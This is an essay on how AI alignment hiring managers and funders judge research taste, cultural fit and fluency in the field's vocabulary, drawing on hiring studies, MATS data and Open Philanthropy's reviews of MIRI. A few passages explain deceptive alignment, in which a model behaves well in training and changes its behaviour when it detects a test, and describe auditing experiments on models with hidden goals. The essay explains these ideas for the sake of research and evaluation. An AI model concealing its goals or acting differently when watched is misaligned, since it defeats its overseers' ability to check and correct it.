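Firms made cultural fit a formal criterion. One consultant thought it shouldn't count but used it because the firm asked. Some evaluators judged fit before meeting the candidates. Blake, one of the invented candidates, had good enough grades and relevant experience, and listed lacrosse, squash and rowing among his interests. A hiring manager at a law firm that saw itself as "rough and tumble" rejected him because of those sports, while a manager at a more patrician bank chose him partly because of lacrosse. In interviews, about four-fifths of evaluators used some version of an "airplane test", asking themselves whether they would enjoy being stranded at an airport with the candidate.

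In these cases the evaluators were openly choosing pleasant company, but similarity also affected how able they thought a candidate was. Some of this effect came from real expertise. A banker who had studied at Yale knew that its degree in ethics, politics and economics was one of the toughest there, while other evaluators might have assumed it was easy. Such knowledge could also hurt candidates whose degrees were undemanding.

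Evaluators also used themselves as the model of a good candidate. Firms told them to look for drive, for example, but gave no clear standards for measuring it. Former college athletes tended to find it in competitive sport, and one of them ranked two athletes above candidates with higher grades, more prestigious universities and relevant experience. A lawyer whose own grades had been uneven thought grades only confirmed an impression of someone's personality. A consulting director said that interviewers who were quick at arithmetic wanted to hire people with the same skill, and that intuitive interviewers wanted intuitive people.

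Many evaluators deliberately favored candidates like themselves. They had been fairly successful, so they reasoned that people with similar experiences would be too. But like reviewers who count only their own method's successes, they rarely saw similar people who had failed, or different people who would have done well if the firm had hired them.

Excitement about a candidate also affected how evaluators judged them. One banker noticed squash on a résumé and immediately ranked its owner first. Another admitted to skipping the numerical questions when an interview was going well, so that a likeable candidate couldn't fail them. In the final meetings, candidates needed somebody to argue for them, and evaluators argued hardest for people they felt a connection with. This sometimes helped candidates who were unlike most evaluators. A soft-spoken banker who felt out of place among confident colleagues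 championed a shy candidate, who got the job. But where most evaluators have similar backgrounds, most candidates with a champion will probably share that background.

### What Rivera's design leaves open

Rivera shows how evaluators reasoned, but not how much their decisions depended on similarity. She didn't sit in on the job interviews or estimate how much a shared hobby raised a candidate's chance of an offer. The invented résumés differed in several ways at once, so the effect of Blake's sports can't be isolated. She found many of her interviewees through referrals and her own contacts, and observed only one firm. She also acknowledges that her Ivy League education may have led people to emphasise high-status pursuits.

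Rivera considered whether cultural matching was really a preference for people of the same sex or race. At the firm she observed, women and ethnic minorities were more likely to get offers than men and white applicants, which makes that explanation less likely there. Résumé qualifications at that firm predicted neither interview ratings nor offers. This is consistent with cultural matching, but interviewers might also have noticed real abilities that don't appear on a résumé. Rivera did not study how well the people hired later performed, so her evidence doesn't show whether the firms chose badly.

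### Criteria that change with the candidate

Rivera's evaluators mostly had settled ideas of merit, drawn from their own lives. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) tested whether people also change their criteria to suit a candidate they already favour. They asked participants to assess male and female applicants for police chief. Some descriptions emphasised toughness and street experience, while others emphasised education and related skills. Participants gave men and women with the same description similar ratings for these qualities. But they tended to rate a quality as more important to the job when a male applicant had it, and didn't do the same for women. Those who shifted their criteria this way also considered themselves more objective.

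The original samples were small, and the result did not replicate when Uhlmann and other researchers repeated the work about fifteen years later with many more people. Men slightly favoured the female applicants, although 184 of the 194 scientists who had tried to predict the result had expected men to favour male applicants. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on the criteria, but participants who considered themselves especially objective adjusted the criteria in favour of women. Some participants had taken part in similar studies before and may have guessed what the experiment was about.

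The original finding about discrimination against women is therefore unreliable. The broader idea that people adjust criteria to suit a favoured candidate has some support, but only from the small original studies and one group of participants in the replication.

If evaluators do adjust their criteria, they have unusual freedom when judging research taste. A police chief has known duties, so a colleague can object if an evaluator suddenly decides that toughness doesn't matter. Taste has no fixed definition, and the two evaluators in the opening example disagreed about whether it means choosing tractable problems or important ones.

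Suppose another evaluator gives the graduate's project 4 out of 10 for importance and 8 for tractability, and gives the mathematician's project 8 and 4. If importance makes up 70% of the taste score, the mathematician wins by 6.8 to 5.2. If tractability makes up 70%, the graduate wins by the same margin. An evaluator who chooses the weights after reading both applications can pick either person while rating both projects accurately, so a colleague who checked the ratings would find nothing wrong with them.

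### Three kinds of fit

Employers can mean at least three things by "fit": shared leisure interests and style, a shared mission, and shared beliefs about the subject. They have different reasons for wanting each, and the evidence on each differs too.

Rivera's evaluators defended using shared leisure interests and style as hiring criteria by pointing to their long hours. They wanted colleagues they could bear at two in the morning, and hoped that people with friends at work would stay longer. Most new recruits left within four years. Rivera notes that similarity can help team members trust each other and communicate, but can also make them pay less attention to the task and reach worse decisions. Getting on with colleagues matters in a small research group, so an employer might reasonably give it some weight, but it isn't evidence that a candidate chooses good problems.

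A shared mission is easier to defend as a hiring criterion than other kinds of cultural fit. Researchers make many decisions that nobody checks, so an employer trying to reduce the risks of AI has good reason to want people who share that aim. MATS, which accepts about 4–7% of applicants to its fellowship, tells applicants that the strongest candidates show "clear mission alignment". It wants people committed to alignment, security and responsible governance rather than to a general career in AI, and expects them to already know the main accounts of how AI could cause harm.

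Psychologists have studied whether fit of this broader kind predicts job performance. Arthur, Bell and colleagues, in *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (2006), combined 36 results on job performance, covering 5,377 people, and eight on whether employees stayed, covering 2,476. Most of the studies measured how well people's values, goals or personality matched those of their organisation. After correcting for measurement error, they estimated a correlation of 0.15 between fit and performance, which would account for about 2% of the variation in performance. For comparison, they cite 0.51 for general mental ability. Fit predicted helpful behaviour around the workplace (0.22) better than performance on the job's main tasks (0.10).

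The correlation between fit and staying was 0.24. Shared values, the closest of these measures to a shared mission, predicted staying better (0.38) but did not predict performance any better (0.14). The estimate for staying comes from only five results and 942 people. *A quantitative review of the relationship between person–organization fit and behavioral outcomes*, by Hoffman and Woehr, also found weak to moderate relationships between fit and both performance and turnover.

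These figures give employers only a limited case for selecting applicants on their values. The performance results all came from people who already had the job, not from applicants, and many of those who fitted badly may never have applied or may have left. The results also varied so much that fit may not predict performance in some workplaces. Even the link between fit and staying is ambiguous. Arthur and colleagues describe psychologist Benjamin Schneider's theory that people are attracted to organisations that share their values, organisations select people who resemble them, and those who don't fit leave, sometimes against their will. If colleagues make dissenters miserable, fit will predict who stays, even though the organisation may be losing people it needs.

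Employers also have to find out whether an applicant shares the mission. One of Rivera's consultants gave a candidate a high score for interest in the firm because she had chosen it for the same reasons he had. An alignment employer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a manager who worries about models hiding their aims asks two applicants why they want to work on alignment. One describes the same worry, and the other is more concerned that rival companies will cut corners on safety. Both may be equally committed to preventing a catastrophe, but the first will probably sound more committed to this manager. The manager would then reward shared beliefs while meaning to reward only a shared mission. Knowing the field's usual vocabulary could also make the first applicant sound more committed.

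Employers have a separate reason to want shared beliefs about the subject. A team that designs safeguards for untrustworthy models will plan more easily if everyone accepts that models might be untrustworthy. Someone who thinks this is nonsense may put little effort into the work or keep reopening a question that the team has settled for practical purposes. But a researcher can test a safeguard well while doubting that anyone will need it, and a doubter may notice when a result depends on an assumption the others take for granted. The job requires a willingness to work from the premise, and an employer can ask candidates about that directly.

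This justification applies to hiring for a particular team. It doesn't extend to a funder choosing between agendas, because a funder doesn't need every grantee to work from the same premise. The studies of fit don't help much here either, because sharing an organisation's values is different from agreeing with it about a disputed factual question, such as whether AI progress will be smooth.

### What alignment employers say they want

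In the last three months of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government and other parts of the field. It concluded from these interviews that research taste was perhaps the most essential skill for technical researchers and the hardest to cultivate. Its definition of taste included setting a project's scope and priorities without constant guidance.

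Organisations value that independence because they have too few senior people to supervise newcomers. They can tolerate few hiring mistakes, so they rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. They find both more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. They give little weight to ordinary academic references, since professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

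Working with a researcher for months gives much better evidence than a conversation about a hobby such as squash, because it shows their execution quality and some of their decisions. Even so, some organisations thought that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. AI companies fill many of their more practical safety roles with their own engineers, but may consider outsiders for safety research if those outsiders have specific expertise or a strong commitment to the mission.

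MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions. It doesn't report how many interviewees mentioned taste or mission, or whether interviewees preferred candidates who shared their beliefs about how hard alignment is or which agendas can help. This omission isn't evidence that they had no such preference, because people may not think of agreement as a separate criterion. An interviewee who thinks an applicant's view is obviously wrong may just say that the applicant lacks taste.

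The shortage of supervisors could strengthen such a preference. An employer who can't check a researcher's decisions wants someone who will make good ones alone, and the easiest test is whether the employer would have made the same decisions. Trusted references could have a similar effect, because mentors judge a fellow's taste by their own. MATS suggests that mentors complete a standard evaluation with separate entries for research taste, execution speed, communication and independence. An employer could then see that a mentor admired a fellow's work but not their choice of problems. But the employer would also need to know what the mentor believes about alignment to interpret the score for taste.

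When interviewed, organisations mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an established agenda. But most of the technical organisations expected to value researchers who can create entirely new approaches more within two years, as AI took over more of the experimental work. Such researchers are likely to question some premises that existing teams share. It is unclear from the interviews whether employers would still credit a candidate with good taste if the candidate's approach implied that the employer's own agenda was a mistake.

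## Fluency in the field's vocabulary

An evaluator who can't yet check an applicant's judgment can still see how the applicant writes. Someone who uses terms such as "scalable oversight" correctly and anticipates the usual objections sounds like someone who thinks well about alignment. Fluent applicants have usually spent time with the literature, insiders find their proposals easier to read, and they sound like members of the community. Only the first of these is evidence of competence, and it is partial, because people can read a great deal about a field and still choose bad problems in it.

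An evaluator reading forty applications understands familiar phrases immediately but has to work out unfamiliar ones, and may mistake that effort for a fault in the idea. People learn vocabulary from colleagues as well as from papers, so someone who has spent a summer among alignment researchers will probably sound more fluent than someone who has read the same papers alone. Rewarding fluency therefore partly rewards access to the right people, much as cultural matching did at the firms Rivera studied.

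Many terms also carry premises. For example, a proposal to "detect schemers" presupposes that models may have goals and hide them. An applicant who doubts this may avoid the phrase or qualify it at length, and will seem less fluent as a result. An evaluator who treats fluency as a sign of knowledge may therefore be partly rewarding agreement without realizing it.

### One idea in two vocabularies

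In alignment terms, the graduate's hidden-goal proposal from the opening example might read:

> We will train a model organism with a misaligned objective and run a blind auditing game to test whether interpretability tools reveal the objective where black-box evaluations fail.

An engineer trained in control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as aircraft and power grids, might propose the same experiment like this:

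> We will build a controller that optimises an objective known only to us. Its behaviour may be consistent with several objectives, so input and output data may not identify the true one. We will test whether a second team can identify it by also measuring the controller's internal state.

In statistics and control theory, data identify a quantity if no other value of it would have produced the same data. Suppose a delivery robot always takes the shortest route, and that route always uses the least fuel. Nobody can tell by watching the robot whether it is minimising distance or fuel, but looking inside it might show which.

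| Version | What a reader can infer | What a reader can't infer |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment terms | The applicant has read recent alignment work, or had help from someone who has, and probably knows of similar experiments | That the applicant understands why tests of behaviour might fail, could run the experiment, or came up with the idea |
| Control-theory terms | The applicant, or whoever helped, can explain why behaviour might not reveal an objective | That the applicant knows nothing about alignment research, doesn't care about its aims, or couldn't work with language models |

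Both proposals address the same question, so they deserve the same mark for choosing it. The engineer might unknowingly repeat a published experiment, but an evaluator can check for that directly. The engineer's version also gives the reason for the experiment, which the alignment version leaves out. Insiders will fill in the reason without noticing, and may then credit the applicant with their own reasoning.

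### The case for rewarding fluency

Shared terms often mark real distinctions. "Deceptive alignment" means that a model behaves well in training so that it can keep a different goal afterwards. This differs from having an ambiguous goal. The delivery robot will take the same route whether or not an inspector is watching, but a deceptively aligned model might change its behaviour if it detects a test. Standard system identification methods generally assume that the system isn't trying to defeat them, so the engineer might leave out a control that an alignment researcher would think of immediately.

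Misusing a term can reveal a misunderstanding. An applicant who calls any model that gives false answers "deceptively aligned" has missed the distinction between deception and error, and may design an experiment that catches only ordinary errors. Correct use is weaker evidence of understanding, because people can copy a phrase. An evaluator could ask what result would distinguish a deceptive model from an ambiguous one. An engineer who has never heard the term might answer well, while a fluent applicant might not.

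Some kinds of work may need the long exposure to a field that fluency indicates. According to a summary of *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, strong conceptual thinkers who can connect theory with experiments develop only through extensive study, debate and immersion in discussions of AI safety. But people immersed in a community learn its opinions along with its distinctions, so a reviewer can't tell from an applicant's fluency which of the two they have learned.

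Experimental work may require less of this fluency. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda asks applicants to spend about 12 hours on a problem in mechanistic interpretability. Another posting of the call, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, reports that five of Nanda's eight scholars in an earlier cohort had minimal experience in this subfield but were doing "fantastically". This is their mentor's opinion of a small, carefully chosen group, but it is a reason not to treat unfamiliarity with a subfield as a lack of ability.

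### Evidence that wording affects scores

Wording can predict scores even when reviewers don't know who wrote a proposal. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019), in *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, analysed 6,794 proposals that life scientists in the US submitted to the Gates Foundation between 2008 and 2017. Reviewers couldn't see the applicants' names but still gave women significantly lower scores. Applicants' publication records, earlier applications and choice of topic didn't explain the gap.

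Women used narrow words, which are specific to a topic, more often than men did, and broad words less often. Reviewers tended to score proposals with narrow words lower than those with broad words. After the researchers adjusted for the wording of titles and descriptions, the gap between men's and women's scores shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

The preference for broad words didn't help reviewers pick better projects, since those words had a neutral or negative relationship with applicants' later results, such as publications and NIH grants. Kolev and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have been too ready to believe broad descriptions. Wording may still reflect content, because two malaria researchers might use different words to describe different experiments. Narrow words are closer to technical jargon than broad ones are, so the study doesn't support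 the idea that specialist vocabulary always raises scores. Alignment research has both broad terms, such as "catastrophic risk", and narrow ones, such as "sparse autoencoder", and evaluators might react differently to each.

Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", appeared in grant proposals. Their sample included 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, plus 2,649 to the NIH and 561 to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) from a single university. The typical proposal contained about one such word per hundred. At Novo Nordisk, one more per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after adjusting for the applicant's record and other features. For a typical proposal, that would mean a chance of funding of about 20% instead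 of 15%. In the combined American sample, the same increase was associated with odds about a third higher.

Applicants may use stronger words for stronger ideas. At Novo Nordisk, proposals with more promotional words cited more unusual combinations of earlier work, a measure of novelty, and those that were funded led to papers in journals with higher citation rates. But this measure didn't predict funding, so reviewers can't have favoured promotional proposals just because they were more novel in this sense.

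Peng and colleagues also replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms, such as "specific" for "unique". A language model rated roughly nine in ten of the American proposals less positive after they replaced every such word. No human reviewer scored the altered versions, so it is unknown how much the change would have affected funding decisions. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Kolev and colleagues measured how well applicants used their field's terms.

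### What AI writing tools do to the signal

Fluency is informative only if good applicants write fluently more often than weak ones. Suppose half of all applicants are good, and that 80% of the good ones and 40% of the weak ones write fluently. A fluent applicant then has a 67% chance of being good. If AI tools raise those shares to 95% and 90%, the chance falls to 51%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from fluency.

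Tailored writing also became a weaker signal on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied proposals for coding work. Before AI writing tools became common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who did it were more likely to complete the job. Once the tools were widespread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. In a simulation of the earlier market without any written signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

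Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website after it introduced a tool that wrote cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that workers had written without the tool, probably because employers couldn't tell which letters the tool had written. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores from past jobs, which Cui and colleagues think may favour established workers over newcomers.

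*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that complex writing had become a misleading sign of quality. Preprints with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI assistance, but less likely if they did. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers who can no longer rely on writing may turn to an author's pedigree and institution. Their data end in June 2024, when AI tools wrote much worse than they do now.

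Grant reviewers at the NIH don't seem to have discounted AI-assisted writing. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, analysed confidential proposals and public awards (5,700 and 131,000 respectively, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals*, 2026). They estimated AI use from the wording of abstracts and compared proposals by the same scientist. High AI use was associated with a 4-point higher chance of NIH funding than low use, but there was no detectable difference at the NSF. At both agencies, proposals with more AI use were closer in content to recently funded projects.

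The study doesn't prove that AI caused either pattern, because scientists may use it more for some kinds of project than others. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian speculates that AI may help proposals fit established templates and that reviewers may reward projects that look safe and easy to carry out.

Differences in feedback might explain why employers reacted and NIH reviewers apparently didn't. Employers on Freelancer.com soon find out whether a worker has finished the job, and the employers who cut their reliance on tailoring the most were those who had recently hired. Grant reviewers seldom get such quick feedback. Alignment evaluators get even less, so they could go on rewarding fluent prose long after it stops being informative.

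AI tools could also make judgments fairer. The engineer could ask one to rewrite the control-theory proposal in alignment terms, and evaluators would have less reason to favour the graduate's version. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI may help outsiders get past a discipline's jargon. But if the tool also makes the proposal more like recently funded work, it may remove what was unusual about the engineer's approach.

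Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* reports that Wilsdon and Rees consider bans on AI-written applications impossible to enforce, and want funders to rely less on written proposals and more on applicants' teams and past research. That would be hard on newcomers to alignment, who have little past research to show. Evaluators might rely on references instead. At MATS, references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other types of reference did, but they predicted mentors' later evaluations only modestly. Such a reference is also much harder for an outsider to get than an AI tool's help with vocabulary.

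### What is known about alignment applicants

No study has tested whether alignment evaluators rate an idea higher when the applicant uses the field's vocabulary. A simple test would be to give each evaluator one of the two versions of the graduate's proposal at random and compare their scores for taste.

The closest evidence comes from the fellowship programme's summer 2026 cohort. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* uses a score for each applicant's theory of change, an account of how their work would lead to the result they want. Of the applicants who scored in the top fifth, mentors put 15.1% on their lists of people to accept, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The correlation was weak, at 0.14. A high score could reflect understanding, commitment, agreement with the mentors or just familiar phrasing. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval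 scores?* notes that mentors hadn't yet evaluated this cohort's work, so nobody could check whether applicants with high scores did better research.

Many applicants for experimental work took a written test of research taste, in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, the 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4. Mentors ranked only 3 of the 24, compared with 26 of the 55 in the top tier, and MATS concludes that mentors looked past the score when there was evidence of misuse. Applicants who misused AI undetected would have kept their high scores, and mentors could have credited them with taste that came from the AI tool.

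## Judging a researcher apart from the worldview behind the agenda

An evaluator who rejects an agenda may still need to know whether the person pursuing it is a good researcher. It helps to answer three questions separately: how likely the agenda's premise is to be true, how valuable the work would be if it were, and how well the researcher would carry it out. Multiplying the answers gives a funder a rough estimate of the grant's expected value.

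Suppose two researchers, A and B, apply for funding, and their work would be equally valuable if their premises were true. Two evaluators agree that B's execution is much better than A's, but they disagree about the premises.

| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Execution quality, according to both evaluators | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| First evaluator's probability that the premise is true | 0.6 | 0.1 |
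| First evaluator's result | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Second evaluator's probability that the premise is true | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Second evaluator's result | 0.05 | 0.54 |

The first evaluator expects more than three times as much from A as from B, and the second expects more than ten times as much from B as from A, although their execution scores are identical. If the evaluators reported only the results, the funder might think they disagreed about B's ability. A result of 0.09 could also describe someone with a premise of 0.9 and execution of 0.1. The funder should probably turn down someone with those scores, but might offer B a different problem.

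The premises affect the ranking more than execution does because their probabilities differ by a factor of six, while the execution scores differ by a factor of less than two. For the first evaluator to prefer B, the probability of B's premise would have to exceed 0.33, or B's work would have to be over 3.3 times as valuable as A's if its premise were true. A funder who trusted both evaluators equally would give each premise a probability of 0.35. B would then score 0.315 and A 0.175, entirely because of B's better execution.

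This calculation assumes that the work is worthless if the premise is false. But B might still train good researchers or build a tool that others can use. If B's work kept a fifth of its value even when the premise was false, the first evaluator's result for B would rise from 0.09 to 0.25, close to A's 0.30.

### Why the premise can't be removed entirely

Taste includes choosing the problem, and whether a problem is worth choosing depends on its premise. An evaluator who looked only at execution would have to give full marks to someone who calculated horoscopes without error. An evaluator who thinks a premise is probably false also has some reason to doubt the judgment of anyone who accepts it, as the Bayesian calculation showed.

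Rating a researcher's premise and execution separately can make it easier to notice when an evaluator marks them down for the premise and then again for the execution, which the halo effect makes likely. It also helps colleagues see what they disagree about. Any score for taste will still depend partly on the evaluator's worldview.

### Tests that do not require agreement

An evaluator can ask whether a researcher's choice of problem follows from their own premises. Suppose the mathematician from the opening example expects dangerous AI within five years but thinks a theory of goals will take thirty. Even an evaluator who agrees with both estimates should ask how the theory could arrive in time. If the mathematician expects to have forty years, the choice makes more sense. This test measures whether the reasoning is consistent, so someone who reasons well from a false premise will also pass.

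The evaluator can also ask what would change the researcher's mind. A good answer describes something that might happen during the project. For example, the graduate might promise to stop relying on interpretability if the second team could find hidden goals only in models that had already revealed them in their behaviour. An answer like "if alignment turned out to be easy" is too vague. But applicants can prepare for this question, or name evidence that they know will never appear.

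A record of dropping work when the evidence turns against it is harder to fake. Wentworth's imaginary Alice, who left a hard problem after seeing that she was getting nowhere, would do well on this test despite having produced nothing. Newcomers have shorter records, but an evaluator can ask them why they abandoned an idea. People also abandon projects because funding or fashion has changed. Evaluators' worldviews also affect when they think the evidence has turned against a project, so an experimentalist might think a theorist should have given up years ago.

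Evaluators should apply these tests to applicants they agree with too. Otherwise, like Mahoney's referees, they will find faults mainly where they disagree.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, used a similar breakdown in 2016 when it reviewed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At the time, the non-profit worked mainly on agent foundations, which includes the theory of how a highly reliable AI system should reason and make decisions. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, call this approach one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety.

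MIRI submitted five recent results that it considered noteworthy. According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewers included four of its technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer.

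Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, wanted the outside reviewers to judge the papers' reasoning, novelty, difficulty and significance within their subject. He wanted the advisers to judge how much progress the papers made on MIRI's agenda, leaving aside whether the agenda was any good, and then how much such results would reduce the risks from AI.

The advisers' forms also had separate questions about whether the obstacle MIRI hoped to overcome was real and how much the paper would help if it was. One paper was about how a program could check proofs about later versions of itself, even though Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one adviser doubted that practical AI systems would face this obstacle, but called the paper a meaningful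 step forward if they did. The adviser found its assumptions somewhat less plausible than those behind other safety research, but thought the case for its relevance was significantly stronger if those assumptions were true. Overall, they considered it about as promising as other proposals.

A second adviser also doubted the obstacle was real and thought there were probably easier ways around it. This adviser found the paper technically impressive but less promising than usual as safety research. Without the separate answers, a reader might have mistaken that verdict for a low opinion of the researchers' ability.

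Another paper was about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has worked out yet, such as the claim that a very distant digit of pi is 7. One outside reviewer objected that the method would be extremely slow, and that the paper hadn't explained why the properties it guaranteed were the right ones. An adviser pointed out that the guarantees covered only what a system would do eventually, while a real system has to act after a limited time. The same adviser wrote that the paper "doesn't feel to my aesthetic like the sort of deep result" that illuminates other things, but thought it very possible that this judgment was wrong.

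People with opposed worldviews could check how slow the method was, but would find it much harder to settle whether the result was deep. They did agree about some faults in execution. When an outside reviewer found gaps in a third paper's proof, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, accepted that the proof was "a bit lax" and pointed to a published clarification.

Reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally didn't think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. They thought the work especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. Ten years later, the leading AI systems are built this way, so the advisers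 were right to take that possibility seriously. This doesn't settle whether better theory would have helped developers align those systems.

### How the funder handled its uncertainty

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that MIRI's agenda had little potential compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second conclusion "particularly tentative" because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work. It thought it could justify any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and settled on $500,000 for one year.

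Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about these issues the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy thought his optimism might reflect a deeper understanding of the problem. But he had also written a paper with MIRI researchers, so the funder faced a small version of the tradeoff between expertise and bias that Li studied at the NIH.

Several reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had explained the alignment problem early and in detail, had helped other researchers and organisations get started, and might attract more people to the field. Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI's unusual pessimism because it might help researchers understand how standard approaches could fail.

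The two organisations' shared values, particularly those of effective altruism, also counted in MIRI's favour. Homophily may therefore have increased the grant even though the organisations disagreed about research. A similar group with the same papers but no connection to effective altruism would have had a weaker case.

### MIRI's reply

MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' criticisms reasonable, but was more confident than they were that the papers were important steps. Two of the papers had led to logical induction, a stronger result that most of the reviewers hadn't seen. Logical induction is a method for reasoning about mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them.

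In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) attributed most of the difference in research priorities to two premises. Compared with the advisers, he thought it was harder to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more likely that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people would build first. If he was right about the source of the disagreement, more reviews of the proofs wouldn't have resolved it. Soares also wrote that choosing which puzzles to pursue depends on mathematical intuitions that are very difficult to explain. Here he came close to saying that MIRI and the advisers had different research taste.

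Soares had sent Beckstead predictions before the reviews. For the paper on mathematical probabilities, he gave a 45% chance that advisers would call it good progress on MIRI's agenda, but only a 20% chance that they would call it good for reducing AI risk. He evidently expected them to separate the two questions.

MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. That may be true of much unusual research, but if so, bad reviews can't count for much against the work, and the prediction does poorly on the test of naming what would change one's mind. Soares did better when he wrote that he would be very surprised if an adviser understood exactly why MIRI cared about the problem and still thought the paper had no bearing on it.

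### Why the grants grew

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI four grants for general support between 2016 and 2020, which came to about $14.6 million.

| Year | Sum | Period | Main reason given for the size of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Other benefits and uncertainty, despite strong reservations about the research |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | A very positive review of logical induction |
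| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | The combined judgments of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | The combined judgments of a committee |

The 2017 review came from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and widely considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) that it had not previously found a comparable researcher so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It remained sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now had a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had since made several others in the field.

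One enthusiastic review is weak evidence that research will probably succeed, since a funder that asks enough people is likely to find someone who likes it. But it can be a good reason to raise a very low estimate of the research's chances, particularly if the potential benefit is large.

Dewey estimated in 2017 that MIRI's theory of reliable agents, even if it matured, had only about a 10% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI. He would have estimated about 20% if people did relatively little other alignment research, but he thought training AI to reason in ways that people approve of was more promising. He thought 1% was too low, partly because MIRI's researchers were thoughtful and had a good record of thinking about AI risk.

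Dewey took most AI researchers' lack of interest in the theory as evidence against it, but he was careful about how much weight to give this because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on philosophical decision theory either, and he was fairly sure that work was a significant advance. He thought a 10% chance still justified some support because other funders were likely to neglect the work. A comment on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes a similar argument that controversial research is useful if it explores assumptions that no other group is exploring.

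The 2019 and 2020 grants are harder to explain. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020 that it still saw the basic arguments for and against funding MIRI much as before, and that a committee for effective altruism support had set the sum. According to MIRI (2020), Open Philanthropy's money would cover roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. The committee may have had good reasons for the large increase, but an outsider can't tell from this explanation whether it had a higher opinion of the agenda, the researchers or MIRI's other work.

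### What happened afterwards

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares announced that a research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. This is good evidence that they could drop work they had cared about. The failure doesn't prove the 2016 reviewers right, because the programme was a newer attempt to find a different foundation for building AI, and MIRI continued some of its agent foundations work.

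Soares couldn't tell whether the programme had failed because of how MIRI carried it out, because the problem was so hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. If the people who did the work can't tell poor execution from a wrong premise after several years, an evaluator will find it even harder to do so from an application. MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals, so a critic could say they had given up an approach without questioning the worldview behind it.

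They had changed more basic beliefs before. According to Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI's founders originally wanted to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 they were working on alignment instead. Twenty years later, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time. By late 2025, according to MIRI (2025), it supported only a small amount of in-house alignment research.

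Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025 and now describes itself as a funder and adviser that works with many donors. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds much of its grantmaking, gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Because MIRI now works mostly on communication and policy, the gift is little evidence of whether he has come to agree with MIRI's earlier research agenda.

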